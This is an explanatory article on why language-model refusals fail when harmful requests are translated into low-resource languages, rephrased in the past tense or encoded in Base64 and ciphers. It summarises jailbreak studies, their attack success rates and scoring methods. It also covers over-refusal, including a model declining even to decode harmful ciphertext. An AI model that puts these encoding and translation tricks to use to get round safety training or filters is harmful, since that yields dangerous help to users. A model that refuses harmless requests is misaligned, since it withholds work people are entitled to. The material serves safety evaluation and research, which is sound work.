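# How refusals fail across languages, tenses and encodings in language models

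## How models are trained to refuse, and what mismatched generalization means

Large language models generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next. The companies that turn these models into chat assistants also train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or building a weapon. But a model that refuses a request in English sometimes answers the same request in another language, in the past tense or in a simple code, even though it can read all of these. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) named this failure mismatched generalization and attributed it to training models in stages that use very different amounts and kinds of text.

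### From predicting text to refusing

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer has the model predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in passages from a huge body of text, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token more likely. Nobody has to label anything, because the next token is already in the text. Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download, was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A model at this stage has learned languages, programming and a great many facts, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. It has also picked up some of the internet's bias and toxicity, as *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) points out.

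Instruction tuning trains a language model to reply like an assistant. People write good replies to a range of prompts, and the model trains on these supervised examples until it produces similar replies. Preference tuning then uses comparisons. Annotators pick the better of two replies to the same prompt, a separate reward model learns to predict their picks, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its replies earn higher rewards. A newer method, direct preference optimization, drops the reward model and trains on the pairs of replies directly. Peláez-González and colleagues considered it an open question which method gives the safer model.

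Safety training applies the same tools to harmful requests. For Beam, Reflection AI first gave a model the company's written safety policy and had it draft several lines of reasoning and an answer for each request. A second model discarded drafts that helped with harm or refused something harmless, and another rewrote the rest to read as reasoning from principles rather than recitation. Reflection AI then trained Beam's safety model on the results without showing it the policy. Reinforcement learning followed, rewarding the model only for refusing harmful requests or steering away from them, and for answering harmless ones. These goals conflicted during reinforcement learning, when refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3 percent in relative terms while answers to harmless ones fell by 10.5 percent. A later stage, which merged the safety model with a more capable one, reversed about half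 of the gain in refusals and most of the loss in answers.

Safety training uses little data. Safety examples made up 1.6 percent of the supervised set for Beam's safety model, and safety tasks made up 5 percent of its reinforcement learning mix. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists 3,613 safety examples, with prompts in English and Korean, or about one in every 2,500 examples in that model's supervised set. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes a corpus of about 370,000 records and 200 million tokens for an extra safety stage between pretraining and instruction tuning. That is roughly one token for every 119,000 in Beam's pretraining text, but the two figures come from different models, so the ratio is meaningful only as an order of magnitude.

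Safety training data are narrow as well as few, largely for practical reasons. Developers can collect pretraining text, but someone has to make safety examples. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) report in *How I Aligned Your Model* that, outside English, native speakers willing to do this unpleasant work are expensive and slow to recruit. Translating examples with a model is cheaper, but they note that a well-trained model often refuses to translate the harmful prompts that refusal training needs. Peláez-González and colleagues argue more generally that no preference dataset can feasibly cover everything in the pretraining text.

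Safety training can work with a small dataset, because preference learning needs fewer examples than other methods and a model can generalize from them. Its success depends on how far the model generalizes. Developers also widen the range of training examples. The reinforcement learning tasks for Beam, for instance, include requests that people or programs had disguised, some of them by encoding.

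### Two ways for a refusal to fail

Wei and colleagues proposed two failure modes of safety training. Competing objectives arise when what a model has learned about safety conflicts with what it has learned about following instructions and continuing text. Mismatched generalization arises when safety training does not extend to a domain in which the model has capabilities. In their account, the input is then out-of-distribution for the safety data, meaning unlike its examples, but still within the scope of the much broader pretraining text.

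Suppose a developer trains a book-club assistant never to reveal how a novel ends, and a reader asks for a summary that leaves nothing out. The assistant has learned both to follow instructions and to withhold endings, and it can't do both. This is a case of competing objectives. Now suppose that every training example of the rule was in English, and a reader asks in Portuguese how the novel ends. The assistant reads Portuguese well and gives the ending away. This is a case of mismatched generalization, because the assistant fails without any conflict between objectives. It never learned to apply the rule in Portuguese.

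The main example of mismatched generalization in *Jailbroken* was Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters, which GPT-4 had evidently learned to read. Wei and colleagues offered both failure modes as hypotheses. They could confirm them only indirectly, because they had no access to the training data of GPT-4 or Claude v1.3, the strongest models they tested. Peláez-González and colleagues later added a third weakness, lack of robustness, for kinds of harm that the safety data cover with too few examples. The line between this and mismatched generalization is blurry, because having too few examples is close to having none. Translations, changes of tense and encodings are mostly cases of mismatched generalization, because they change how a request is expressed but not the kind of harm involved.

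### When a failure counts

The form of a request is the way it is expressed, as distinct from what it asks for. For example, "How do people bake bread?" becomes "Wie backt man Brot?" in German and "How did people bake bread?" in the past tense. In a code that replaces each letter with its position in the alphabet, it becomes "8-15-23 4-15 16-5-15-16-12-5 2-1-11-5 2-18-5-1-4."

The German sentence and the string of numbers have the same meaning as the original request, although a reader needs the key to decode the numbers. The past-tense sentence may have a different meaning, because a page on communal ovens in medieval villages would answer it fully without explaining how to bake a loaf. Some requests that look harmful in the present tense become real history questions in the past tense, and a model that answers them has not necessarily failed.

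A case counts as mismatched generalization only if the altered request means the same as the original, the model understands the altered request, and the model refuses the original.

Keeping a prompt's meaning the same takes work even in translation. Neuwinger and colleagues require every translated prompt to keep its harmful intent, so that a helpful reply would still be unsafe, and to read fluently, because otherwise an evaluation measures the quality of the translation. They had a model judge check each prompt, then asked fluent or native speakers with safety expertise to rate a sample. The raters agreed with 91 percent of the "harmful" labels.

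The evidence suggests that models do not always understand the requests they receive. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports a direct test, in which models had to write an English summary of a harmful request's goal and label its intent. Four small models (3 to 14 billion parameters) recovered 99.2 percent of the goals when the request was in English, but only 10.0 to 48.4 percent in four lower-resource languages, meaning languages with less text available for training. Larger models did better, at 60.1 to 94.7 percent. A model that misreads a request may produce something harmless by accident. When the researchers audited 200 replies to Chinese and Hindi requests that their judge had marked as not harmful, 40.0 percent were real refusals, while 51.5 percent were evasive replies in another language or unusable text. Wei and colleagues used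 a cruder check for misunderstanding, applying every alteration to a harmless question to see whether the model could still answer it.

Some well-known test sets fail the requirement that the model refuse the original request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, looked at a collection of 160 "harmful" requests on which models complied between 31 and 52 percent of the time without any alteration. Many of the requests violated no company's policy under any reasonable reading; one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. If a model answers a question in plain English and again in Polish, there is no mismatch to explain. Wei and colleagues therefore ran every request unaltered as a baseline. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3 percent of their 32 curated requests, and Claude v1.3 gave none.

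### How researchers score refusals

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. This rate depends on who decides what counts as harmful and how many tries each request gets.

Human readers are the reference for deciding whether a model has refused. Wei and colleagues labeled about 5,500 responses by hand as a refusal, a harmful answer on the topic of the original request, or unclear. The unclear label matters a good deal for encodings, where a model may return gibberish. Keyword rules, which look for stock refusal phrases at the start of a reply, take far less work. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared such a rule with the agreed verdict of two model judges and found that it erred in both directions. The rule put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8 percent, against 20.9 percent from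 the judges, because that model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers anyway. It put Claude Opus 5's rate at 7.0 percent, against 11.5 percent from the judges, because Opus 5 refuses conversationally, which the rule misses.

Most current studies use another language model to judge responses, which works fairly well but is imperfect. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, checked their judge against human readers on 600 examples and found 92.5 percent agreement. The judge's errors were more often responses wrongly labelled as refusals. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) reports nearly perfect agreement between two model judges (a kappa of 0.954 for refusal, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This suggests that the judges are consistent, but both models could make the same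 mistakes.

Even a fairly accurate judge can invent a difference. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected attack success rate as

expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true rate, TPR is the share of truly harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of other answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 50 percent. If the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on one model's answers, the measured rate is 60 percent. With 0.76 and 0.16 on the other's, it is 46 percent. The judge is right 80 percent of the time in both cases, and the 14-point gap comes entirely from the kind of mistake it makes. The same arithmetic applies when one model answers in two languages and the judge reads one of them better.

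The number of tries can matter even more. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a model can refuse a request on one try and answer it on another. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. For *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, the number of samples in one study that Chouldechova and colleagues analyzed, this probability is 98 percent. Comparing an attack success rate over many tries in an altered form with the rate from one try in plain English therefore shows very little about the effect of the form.

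A refusal may also come from outside the model, because some providers run a separate classifier that blocks a request before or while the model replies. On one set of harmless but alarming-looking prompts, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* attributes 73.7 percent of Opus 5's apparent refusals to such a classifier. Anyone studying what the model learned in training has to exclude those refusals.

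A model can get a low attack success rate by refusing everything, so evaluations also need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. This takes a control set of harmless requests, preferably ones that resemble the harmful set. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) argues for measuring compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones together, because studies that report only one can hardly distinguish a well-calibrated model from one that refuses too much. *PowerBench* (2026) notes, citing two standard over-refusal tests, that models refusing more harmful requests tend to refuse more safe ones too. Control sets are often small. The study with the two agreeing judges had only 50 usable harmless items, too few to settle whether its effects were specific to harmful content.

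Aziz and colleagues combine the two rates into refusal selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. Suppose two invented models each receive 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, one try apiece:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered harmfully | 10 | 10 |
| Harmful requests refused | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless requests refused | 5 | 60 |
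| Attack success rate | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal selectivity | 85 points | 30 points |

The models are equally safe by attack success rate, but Model A distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, while Model B refuses most requests.

Real models differ in the same way. Neuwinger and colleagues translated 200 harmful requests into 60 languages and found an attack success rate of 0.4 percent for both Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B. On matched harmless prompts, Qwen refused 3.5 percent and GPT-OSS 31.8 percent. Selectivity is about 96 points for Qwen and 68 for GPT-OSS, on the generous assumption that every reply the judge did not mark as harmful was a refusal. Human raters accepted only 65 percent of the "harmless" labels, so both over-refusal figures are probably too high, but this seems unlikely to explain a ninefold difference on the same prompts.

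Over-refusal can help show whether training taught models what harmful requests look like or taught them to avoid harm. A model that learned what harmful requests look like should comply with a harmful one when its form is unfamiliar, and should refuse harmless ones that share the familiar wording. A model that learned to avoid harm should refuse harmful requests in any form it can read. It is not always possible to tell the two apart from replies alone because, as Aziz and colleagues point out, a model that fails to recognize a request as harmful gives the same answer as one that recognizes the harm but does not act on it.

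## Encoded requests and the effect of a more capable model

An encoding is a fixed, public rule for writing a text in other characters. Anyone who knows the rule can recover the original text exactly, so encoding a request preserves its meaning. This is harder to guarantee when a request is translated or put in another tense.

### How models come to read encodings

Email programs use Base64 to send pictures and other files through systems built for plain text. A computer stores each letter of "cat" as eight binary digits. Base64 splits the resulting 24 digits into four groups of six and replaces each group with a character from a table of 64, giving "Y2F0". ROT13 is a simple cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so "cat" becomes "png". Other Caesar ciphers move each letter by a different fixed number of places.

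A model can learn the rules of an encoding without deliberate teaching. Programming tutorials and forum answers often print an encoded string beside the text it stands for, and a model in pretraining predicts the next token in those passages better once it has learned the rule. Wei and colleagues thought it likely that GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 had picked up Base64 during pretraining and had then learned to follow instructions written in it.

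Experiments on models without chat training support the general idea. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) reports tests of such models on questions rewritten as strings that look like nonsense to people. Given eight worked examples in ordinary language, the models averaged 38 and 42 percent correct in two comparisons, roughly half their accuracy on the same questions in normal wording. The strings were not Base64, so the result shows only that the models had some ability to read strange text before instruction tuning.

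Models seem to read common encodings better than rare ones. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) gave five models texts in nine ciphers, with one worked example of each, and scored the decoded text from 0 to 1 for how closely it matched the original. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 0.96 and 0.99 on a Caesar cipher, on Morse code and on Atbash, which reverses the alphabet. No model scored above 0.07 on Bacon's cipher, which is old and simple. The models scored about the same on modern encryption, which nobody can read without the key.

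Maskey and colleagues concluded that models decode only what occurs in their pretraining text. Rarity in that text is a plausible explanation, but the experiment could not isolate it, because Bacon's cipher also makes a text nearly eight times longer in tokens and the models' developers do not publish their training text.

### The 2023 Base64 test

Wei and colleagues took 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's. In late April and early May 2023 they sent each one to GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both plainly and in various altered forms. They set the models to choose the most likely word at every step and took one reply per request, so repeated tries can't have inflated the rates. They labelled each reply by hand as a refusal, a harmful answer or unclear, but did not grade the accuracy of harmful answers.

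In the main Base64 condition, both the request and the reply were in Base64. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34 percent of the requests, compared with 3 percent when the researchers asked directly. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 3 percent, and 91 percent of its replies were unclear. It also failed a harmless check question in Base64 that GPT-4 got right. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fewer harmful answers because it couldn't read the text, not because it was safer.

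Each percentage is based on only 32 requests, so 3% is a single request. The table gives the number of harmful answers for each version of the Base64 test.

| What was in Base64 | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Request and reply | 11 | 12 | 1 |
| Request only, labeled as Base64 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Request only, unlabeled | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Reply only | 2 | 1 | 0 |

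GPT-4's rise from one harmful answer to eleven is too large to put down to chance. Every request went through both conditions, so the comparison depends on the requests whose outcome changed. In the worst case for the finding, eleven changed toward a harmful answer and one changed away from it. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur less than one time in a hundred.

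GPT-4 gave two, three and five harmful answers (6 to 16 percent) in the partly encoded conditions, and differences that small could easily be chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that encoding the request mattered more than encoding the reply, but for GPT-4 the gap is only one to three requests, and Claude v1.3 shows no such gap. Their conclusion that combining the two was by far the most effective is better supported. If the two effects had simply added up, GPT-4 would have given about four to six harmful answers instead of eleven, and Claude one or two instead of twelve.

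So the unfamiliar look of the request does not explain the whole effect. Wei and colleagues suggested that the opening words of a reply steer whether the rest of it is a refusal. In one of their published examples, which fits this suggestion, GPT-4 received an encoded request about money laundering, wrote it out in English at the start of its reply, and then refused. By then the reply contained the harmful request in English, the form that safety training covers. A model that has to reply in Base64 never writes the request out in English, and it would also have to refuse in an encoding in which it had probably never been trained to refuse. One example does not show how often GPT-4 decoded the request before refusing, but this would explain the low numbers when it could reply in English.

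Models learn to follow instructions, including those about the format of the reply. The condition with the largest effect therefore probably mixes mismatched generalization with some competing objectives, even though Wei and colleagues present it as the clearest example of mismatched generalization.

A single harmless check question is a weak test of whether a model understands an encoding. Claude v1.3 failed the question in Base64 but gave twelve harmful answers in that encoding, so it could presumably read some Base64. The test can also overestimate understanding. GPT-4 passed it in ROT13, yet 62 percent of its replies to harmful requests in that cipher were unclear.

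### Why a better model can be easier to fool

GPT-4 could read Base64, which made it vulnerable to encoded harmful requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read. Wei and colleagues generalized from this to argue that scaling, meaning training larger models on more data, will not fix mismatched generalization by itself and can make it worse. Pretraining on more text gives a model more abilities, including some that nobody planned, but safety training does not automatically broaden as the model grows. Each new ability that safety training misses gives users another way to make harmful requests.

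"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" (2023) argues that scale makes the problem worse, but only if developers do not extend safety training along with it. The paper supposed that safety data contained nothing as unnatural as Base64. That assumption is now out of date, since Beam's safety training included some encoded requests.

The evidence from 2023 is also mixed. One role-play prompt drew harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo on 66 percent of the requests but none from GPT-4. More capable models can be better at recognizing a crude trick, and they often get more safety training as well. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82 percent less often than GPT-3.5. Because the two models differ in size, data and safety training, comparing them can't show which of these caused a change, but it does show that a model can improve greatly on ordinary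 requests and still have a new weakness on encoded ones.

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe*, found the same pattern with a wider set of ciphers. GPT-4 understood more of the ciphers than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, and it gave more unsafe answers in them.

If developers train a model against each encoding as it turns up, they may stop the known ones without doing much to protect it against the next. Wei and colleagues reported a similar case with Claude v1.3, which had apparently received training against harmful role play. It refused all or nearly all requests in role-play prompts taken from a public website, and under some of those prompts it refused the harmless check question too. But when both the request and the reply were in Base64, it gave twelve harmful answers, compared with GPT-4's eleven.

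### Safeguards that cannot read the request

The filters that some providers run on requests and replies can have the same gap. Wei and colleagues argued that such safeguards may need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a condition they called safety-capability parity.

A filter that looks for the word "cat" will not find it in "Y2F0", its Base64 encoding. Adding "Y2F0" to the list does not help much, because Base64 regroups the bits of the whole text, so the same word can be encoded differently in a different position. For example, "a cat" becomes "YSBjYXQ=", which does not contain "Y2F0". A filter built on a language model handles ordinary paraphrases better, but if it never learned Base64, it cannot read an encoded request or reply. Human reviewers cannot either without a decoding tool.

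The usual way to handle encoded text is to decode it before checking it. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a set of harmful requests for testing refusals, does this in its scoring. It rewords each request in 20 ways, some of them encodings and ciphers, and converts encoded replies to plain text before judging them. This works when the evaluator knows which encoding to expect, but a filter on a public service has no such information and must handle anything the model can read, including forms that no one has listed. Wei and colleagues found that models, when asked, could devise their own ways to disguise text and still read it.

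A developer may not need parity, though, because a filter can block a text without understanding it. Maskey and colleagues discuss a safeguard that flags text to which a language model assigns a very low probability, as it does to most encoded strings. Even a weak model could treat unreadable input as suspicious in this way. Such a filter would also refuse harmless requests, because programmers paste Base64 into chat assistants for ordinary reasons. A filter has to read an encoded string to tell whether it is harmful, so Wei and colleagues' claim holds best for a service whose developer wants to keep encoded text usable.

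Another option, which Maskey and colleagues also include, is to have the model check its own replies. The checker can then read everything the writer can, but it may also miss the same harms. If GPT-4 did not treat an encoded request as harmful when answering it, it might not do so when checking the reply, unless the check were done in plain English.

### Can later models read more ciphers?

Wei and colleagues ended their scaling argument by guessing that GPT-5 might follow instructions in ROT13, which GPT-4 could not do reliably. I know of no direct test of GPT-5 with ROT13, but several other results are relevant.

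Leading models from three companies now routinely decode Base64, an ability that separated GPT-4 from GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), a study of messages hidden in text, included a harmless control in which the messages were written openly in Base64. A Claude, a GPT and a Gemini model recovered 86, 87 and 87 of the 87 messages, respectively. In hexadecimal, another common encoding, they recovered 53, 55 and 55 of 56.

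For ciphers, the closest evidence is Maskey and colleagues' Caesar test, which shifted letters by three places, whereas ROT13 shifts them by thirteen. GPT-4o scored 0.96, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.99 and the smaller GPT-4o mini 0.66, while Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored below 0.3. A shift of three is the textbook version and probably the most common in web text, so a high score there does not guarantee a high score on ROT13. Decoding a text is also easier than following an instruction hidden in it. With those reservations, the guess about reading ability looks right in direction, at least for some developers' models.

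The scaling argument also holds that safeguards would lag behind the new ability. Maskey and colleagues' data are more encouraging on this point. They asked models only to decode, and compared the results on harmless texts and harmful requests in the same cipher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly decoded 99 percent of the harmless Caesar-cipher texts but only 64 percent of the harmful ones.

The details suggest that the drop comes from refusals rather than misreading. When a model gets a letter or two wrong, its share of exact matches falls but its score for partial overlap stays high. Claude's overlap score fell from 1.00 to 0.65 along with its exact matches, as it would if Claude had returned nothing for about a third of the harmful texts. By contrast, GPT-4o's exact matches fell from 90 to 76 percent but its overlap score fell only from 0.98 to 0.95, so it seems to have attempted nearly all the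 texts and made small errors.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet apparently recognized many harmful requests through the cipher and declined even to transcribe them. Maskey and colleagues count that as over-refusal, since decoding a sentence gives no harmful help. Still, the model refused requests in a form where the 2023 account predicts it would not. GPT-4o was willing to decode the requests, but that does not show that its refusals fail on encoded requests, because the test never asked it to carry them out.

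### Results from 2025 and 2026

Few published figures cover encoded requests alone, and even the fuller accounts tend to combine them with other changes. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, with some external safeguards relaxed. OpenAI (2025) used 60 questions that its policies prohibit, each in about 20 variations, including translations, distracting instructions and encodings. An automatic grader scored the replies, and the headline measure averaged only the worst tenth of attempts, so a model with a few bad failures scored poorly even if it resisted everything else.

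The models that reason in writing before they answer resisted most variations. OpenAI's o3 was one of the strongest, and it failed mainly on Base64-style prompts, a few translations into low-resource languages and some combinations of variations. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 occasionally gave harmful answers to requests under various light disguises, including Base64 and ROT13 variants. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which do not reason first, were more broadly vulnerable to light disguises and encodings.

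The remark about o3 describes what its failures had in common, but a model with few failures can have most of them in Base64 and still refuse nearly every Base64 request. When OpenAI read the replies, it also found many errors by its automatic grader. These fell more heavily on the Claude models, whose refusals tended to be less blunt, and OpenAI thought they caused most of the measured gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models. Even so, Base64 had been a known weakness for more than two years by then, and one of the most resistant models in the test still had it.

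xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports tests on thousands of harmful requests in six widely spoken languages. Grok 4 answered at most 1 percent of them, even when xAI added known methods for getting around refusals. The card doesn't list those methods or give results for each, so a reader can't tell whether they included encodings. xAI also credits much of the result to a refusal policy and a warning about such methods in the system prompt, so the figure measures the whole product more than what the model learned in training.

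Combinations of changes are the hardest part for an evaluation to cover. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, found that some combinations of changes to a request drew harmful answers from gpt-oss-20b far more often than the same changes did one at a time, though none of the changes were encodings. OpenAI's examples of o3's failures include Base64 together with other changes, and in the 2023 test the encoded request and the encoded reply each had little effect on its own. An evaluation that tries each encoding alone can therefore report low rates of harmful answers for all of them and miss the combinations that make the model fail.

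## Requests in other languages

A person who writes to a chat assistant in Bengali most likely speaks Bengali, whereas a person who writes in ROT13 is disguising the request. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, therefore distinguished two risks. People whose language was neglected in safety training may receive unsafe answers without trying to get around the model's refusals, and others may deliberately translate a request that the model refuses in English.

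Translations are also harder to study than encodings. When a translated request gets a harmless reply, the model may have refused or misread it, or the translation may have changed the request's meaning.

### The first measurements

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to put the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public dataset, into twelve languages. They sent each version once to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, translated the replies back into English, and labelled each by hand as a harmful answer, a refusal or unclear. They sorted the languages into low-, mid- and high-resource groups of four, following a published classification based on how much data exists for each language. The table gives the results for English and seven of the twelve.

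| Language | Resource group | Harmful answers | Refusals | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | low | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | low | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | low | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | low | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Bengali | mid | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Hindi | high | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| Italian | high | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| English | – | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |

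The paper's headline figure, 79 percent, is higher than any of these. It is the share of requests that drew a harmful answer in at least one of the four low-resource languages. Each request therefore had four tries, while the 1 percent for English comes from a single try. The right comparison is with the other two groups, which also had four languages each. Their combined rates were 22 percent for the mid-resource group and 11 percent for the high-resource group, so the gap is still large. If failures in the four low-resource languages had been unrelated, the combined rate would have been about 84 percent. The requests that got through in one language therefore overlapped with those that got through in another only a little more than they would have by chance.

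Yong and colleagues also sent the requests in Base64, and GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to one of the 520. They suspected that OpenAI had added safeguards since Wei and colleagues' tests that spring, in which encoding both requests and replies had produced harmful answers 34 percent of the time. The two studies used different requests, but the result suggests that OpenAI had protected GPT-4 against a known encoding but not against requests in Zulu.

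Deng and colleagues built MultiJail, a benchmark of 315 harmful requests in English and nine other languages. Native speakers translated the requests, and a separate group checked a sample. The researchers classed a language as low-resource if it made up less than 0.1 percent of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and as high-resource if it made up more than 1 percent. They sent the requests to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and to the same version of GPT-4 that Yong and colleagues used. They used GPT-4 to judge English machine translations of the replies. In a pilot test, its labels agreed closely with those of human readers (a kappa of 0.86).

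| Attack success rate | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% |

Both models were roughly three times as likely to give an unsafe answer in the low-resource languages as in the high-resource ones. These rates are far below Yong and colleagues' figures for Zulu and Scots Gaelic, partly because the two papers define "low-resource" differently. Yong and colleagues class Bengali as mid-resource and Arabic as high-resource, while Deng and colleagues class Bengali as low-resource and Arabic as medium-resource. In Bengali, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 13.3 percent of Yong and colleagues' machine-translated AdvBench requests and 12.7 percent of Deng and colleagues' human-translated MultiJail requests. The agreement may be partly luck, since the requests differed, but it gives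 no sign that machine translation inflated the earlier result.

### Harmful, harmless and irrelevant replies

Two-thirds of GPT-4's replies in Hmong and Guarani were unclear. In many cases it only named the language or translated the request into English, and in one it took a request for a computer script to be about a theatre script. Like refusals, all of these replies count as failed attacks in the attack success rate.

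Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, separated the two. They translated a published set of harmful requests with a machine translation model and sent them to GPT-4. GPT-4 also sorted the replies, translated back into English, into harmful, harmless (the model recognized the harm and refused) and irrelevant. From these counts they computed two measures:

harmful rate = harmful ÷ (harmful + harmless)

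following rate = 1 − irrelevant ÷ all replies

In nine high-resource languages, the harmful rate was 0 to 2 percent and the following rate was at least 98 percent. In nine low-resource languages, taken from a list by the makers of the translation model, the harmful rate was 25 to 38 percent and the following rate was 65 to 82 percent. The paper's introduction gives low-resource rates of 35 and 80 percent, but the figures in its table average 30 and 74 percent.

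Together, the two measures give the shares of irrelevant replies, harmful replies and refusals in a language. Igbo had a harmful rate of 38 percent and a following rate of 72 percent, so out of every 100 replies about 28 were irrelevant, 27 were harmful and 45 were refusals. An ordinary attack success rate would give only the harmful share, about 27 percent.

Ranking the languages in Yong and colleagues' data by harmful rate instead of attack success rate changes their order. Hmong has an attack success rate of 29 percent but a harmful rate of 86 percent, because GPT-4 rarely refused in Hmong when it gave a clear reply. The harmful rate is 76 percent for Zulu, 49 percent for Scots Gaelic and 47 percent for Guarani. The attack success rate measures how often a user would get harmful help. The harmful rate is a better measure of whether refusals carry over to a language, though the requests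 the model understood may have been the easier ones.

Shen and colleagues also tried to close the gap with more training. They started with the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which had no safety training, and trained it on safety examples they had translated into high- and low-resource languages. Supervised training lowered the harmful rate from 77.4 to 57.4 percent in high-resource languages but only from 80.4 to 70.6 percent in low-resource ones. Reinforcement learning with a multilingual reward model lowered it to 66.0 percent in high-resource languages and 78.0 percent in low-resource ones. Training on examples in a single low-resource language helped neither group.

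They concluded that the bottleneck was in pretraining. Deng and colleagues had more success with ChatGPT, which was already a stronger model. They used safety examples in several languages that the model had generated itself, and its unsafe rate on MultiJail fell by about 6 percentage points from an average of 10.2 percent, though it also became somewhat less useful. These results would be consistent if a model must read a language reasonably well before it can learn from safety examples in that language, but the studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

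### Separating the causes of a failure

A high attack success rate in Swahili can have several causes. The model may refuse badly in every language. The requests may be hard to recognize as harmful even in English. Swahili may be difficult for all models, or one particular request may come out oddly in Swahili. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, estimated these causes separately with item response theory, a method from educational testing that works out how able each pupil is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. In their version the models are the pupils, the harmful requests are the questions, and a safe reply is a correct answer. The probability of a safe reply is

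P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]),

where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The first inner bracket describes the model and the second describes the difficulty it faces. When the two are equal, the model gives a safe reply half the time.

The book-club assistant must never reveal how a novel ends. In this example, a reader asks it about one particular ending, first in English and then in Portuguese. The values below are invented.

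| Symbol | Meaning | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | the model's general robustness | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| δ | how much this model gains or loses in this language | 0 | −0.2 |
| β | how hard this request is in English | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| γ | how much harder the language is for all models | 0 | 0.1 |
| τ | extra difficulty of this request in this language | 0 | 0.5 |
| α | how sharply this request separates safe models from unsafe ones | 2 | 2 |

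In English, the expression in brackets is 1.3 − 0.3 = 1.0. Multiplying by α gives 2, and σ(2) is 0.88, so the assistant gives away the ending 12 percent of the time. In Portuguese, the expression is 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2, and σ(0.4) is 0.60, so the assistant gives away the ending 40 percent of the time. If τ were zero, it would do so 20 percent of the time in Portuguese. Most of the increase therefore comes from something about this one request in Portuguese, and the developer should examine the request and its translation before collecting thousands of Portuguese training examples.

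The data alone can't determine all of these numbers, because raising γ for a language and lowering every τ in it by the same amount would leave the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore set δ, γ and τ to zero in English, chose the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages and held their τ close to zero, and assumed that most other values of τ are small. In simulations, this procedure found suitable fixed requests when some requests were harder outside English and others were easier. When 40 percent were harder and none were easier, it did little better than a random choice, and at 50 percent it did worse. The estimates also depend on the reference language. When the researchers replaced English with another language, on average only about 55 of the 100 largest gaps remained in the top 100.

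Zhang and colleagues ran MultiJail through 61 model configurations in ten languages, with ten replies to each request, or about 1.9 million replies in all. The configurations were 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, each run at up to four randomness settings. Most were the companies' smaller and cheaper models. GPT-5.2 judged the replies. On a sample of 300, it agreed with one human rater on 93 percent of the verdicts and with another on 97 percent.

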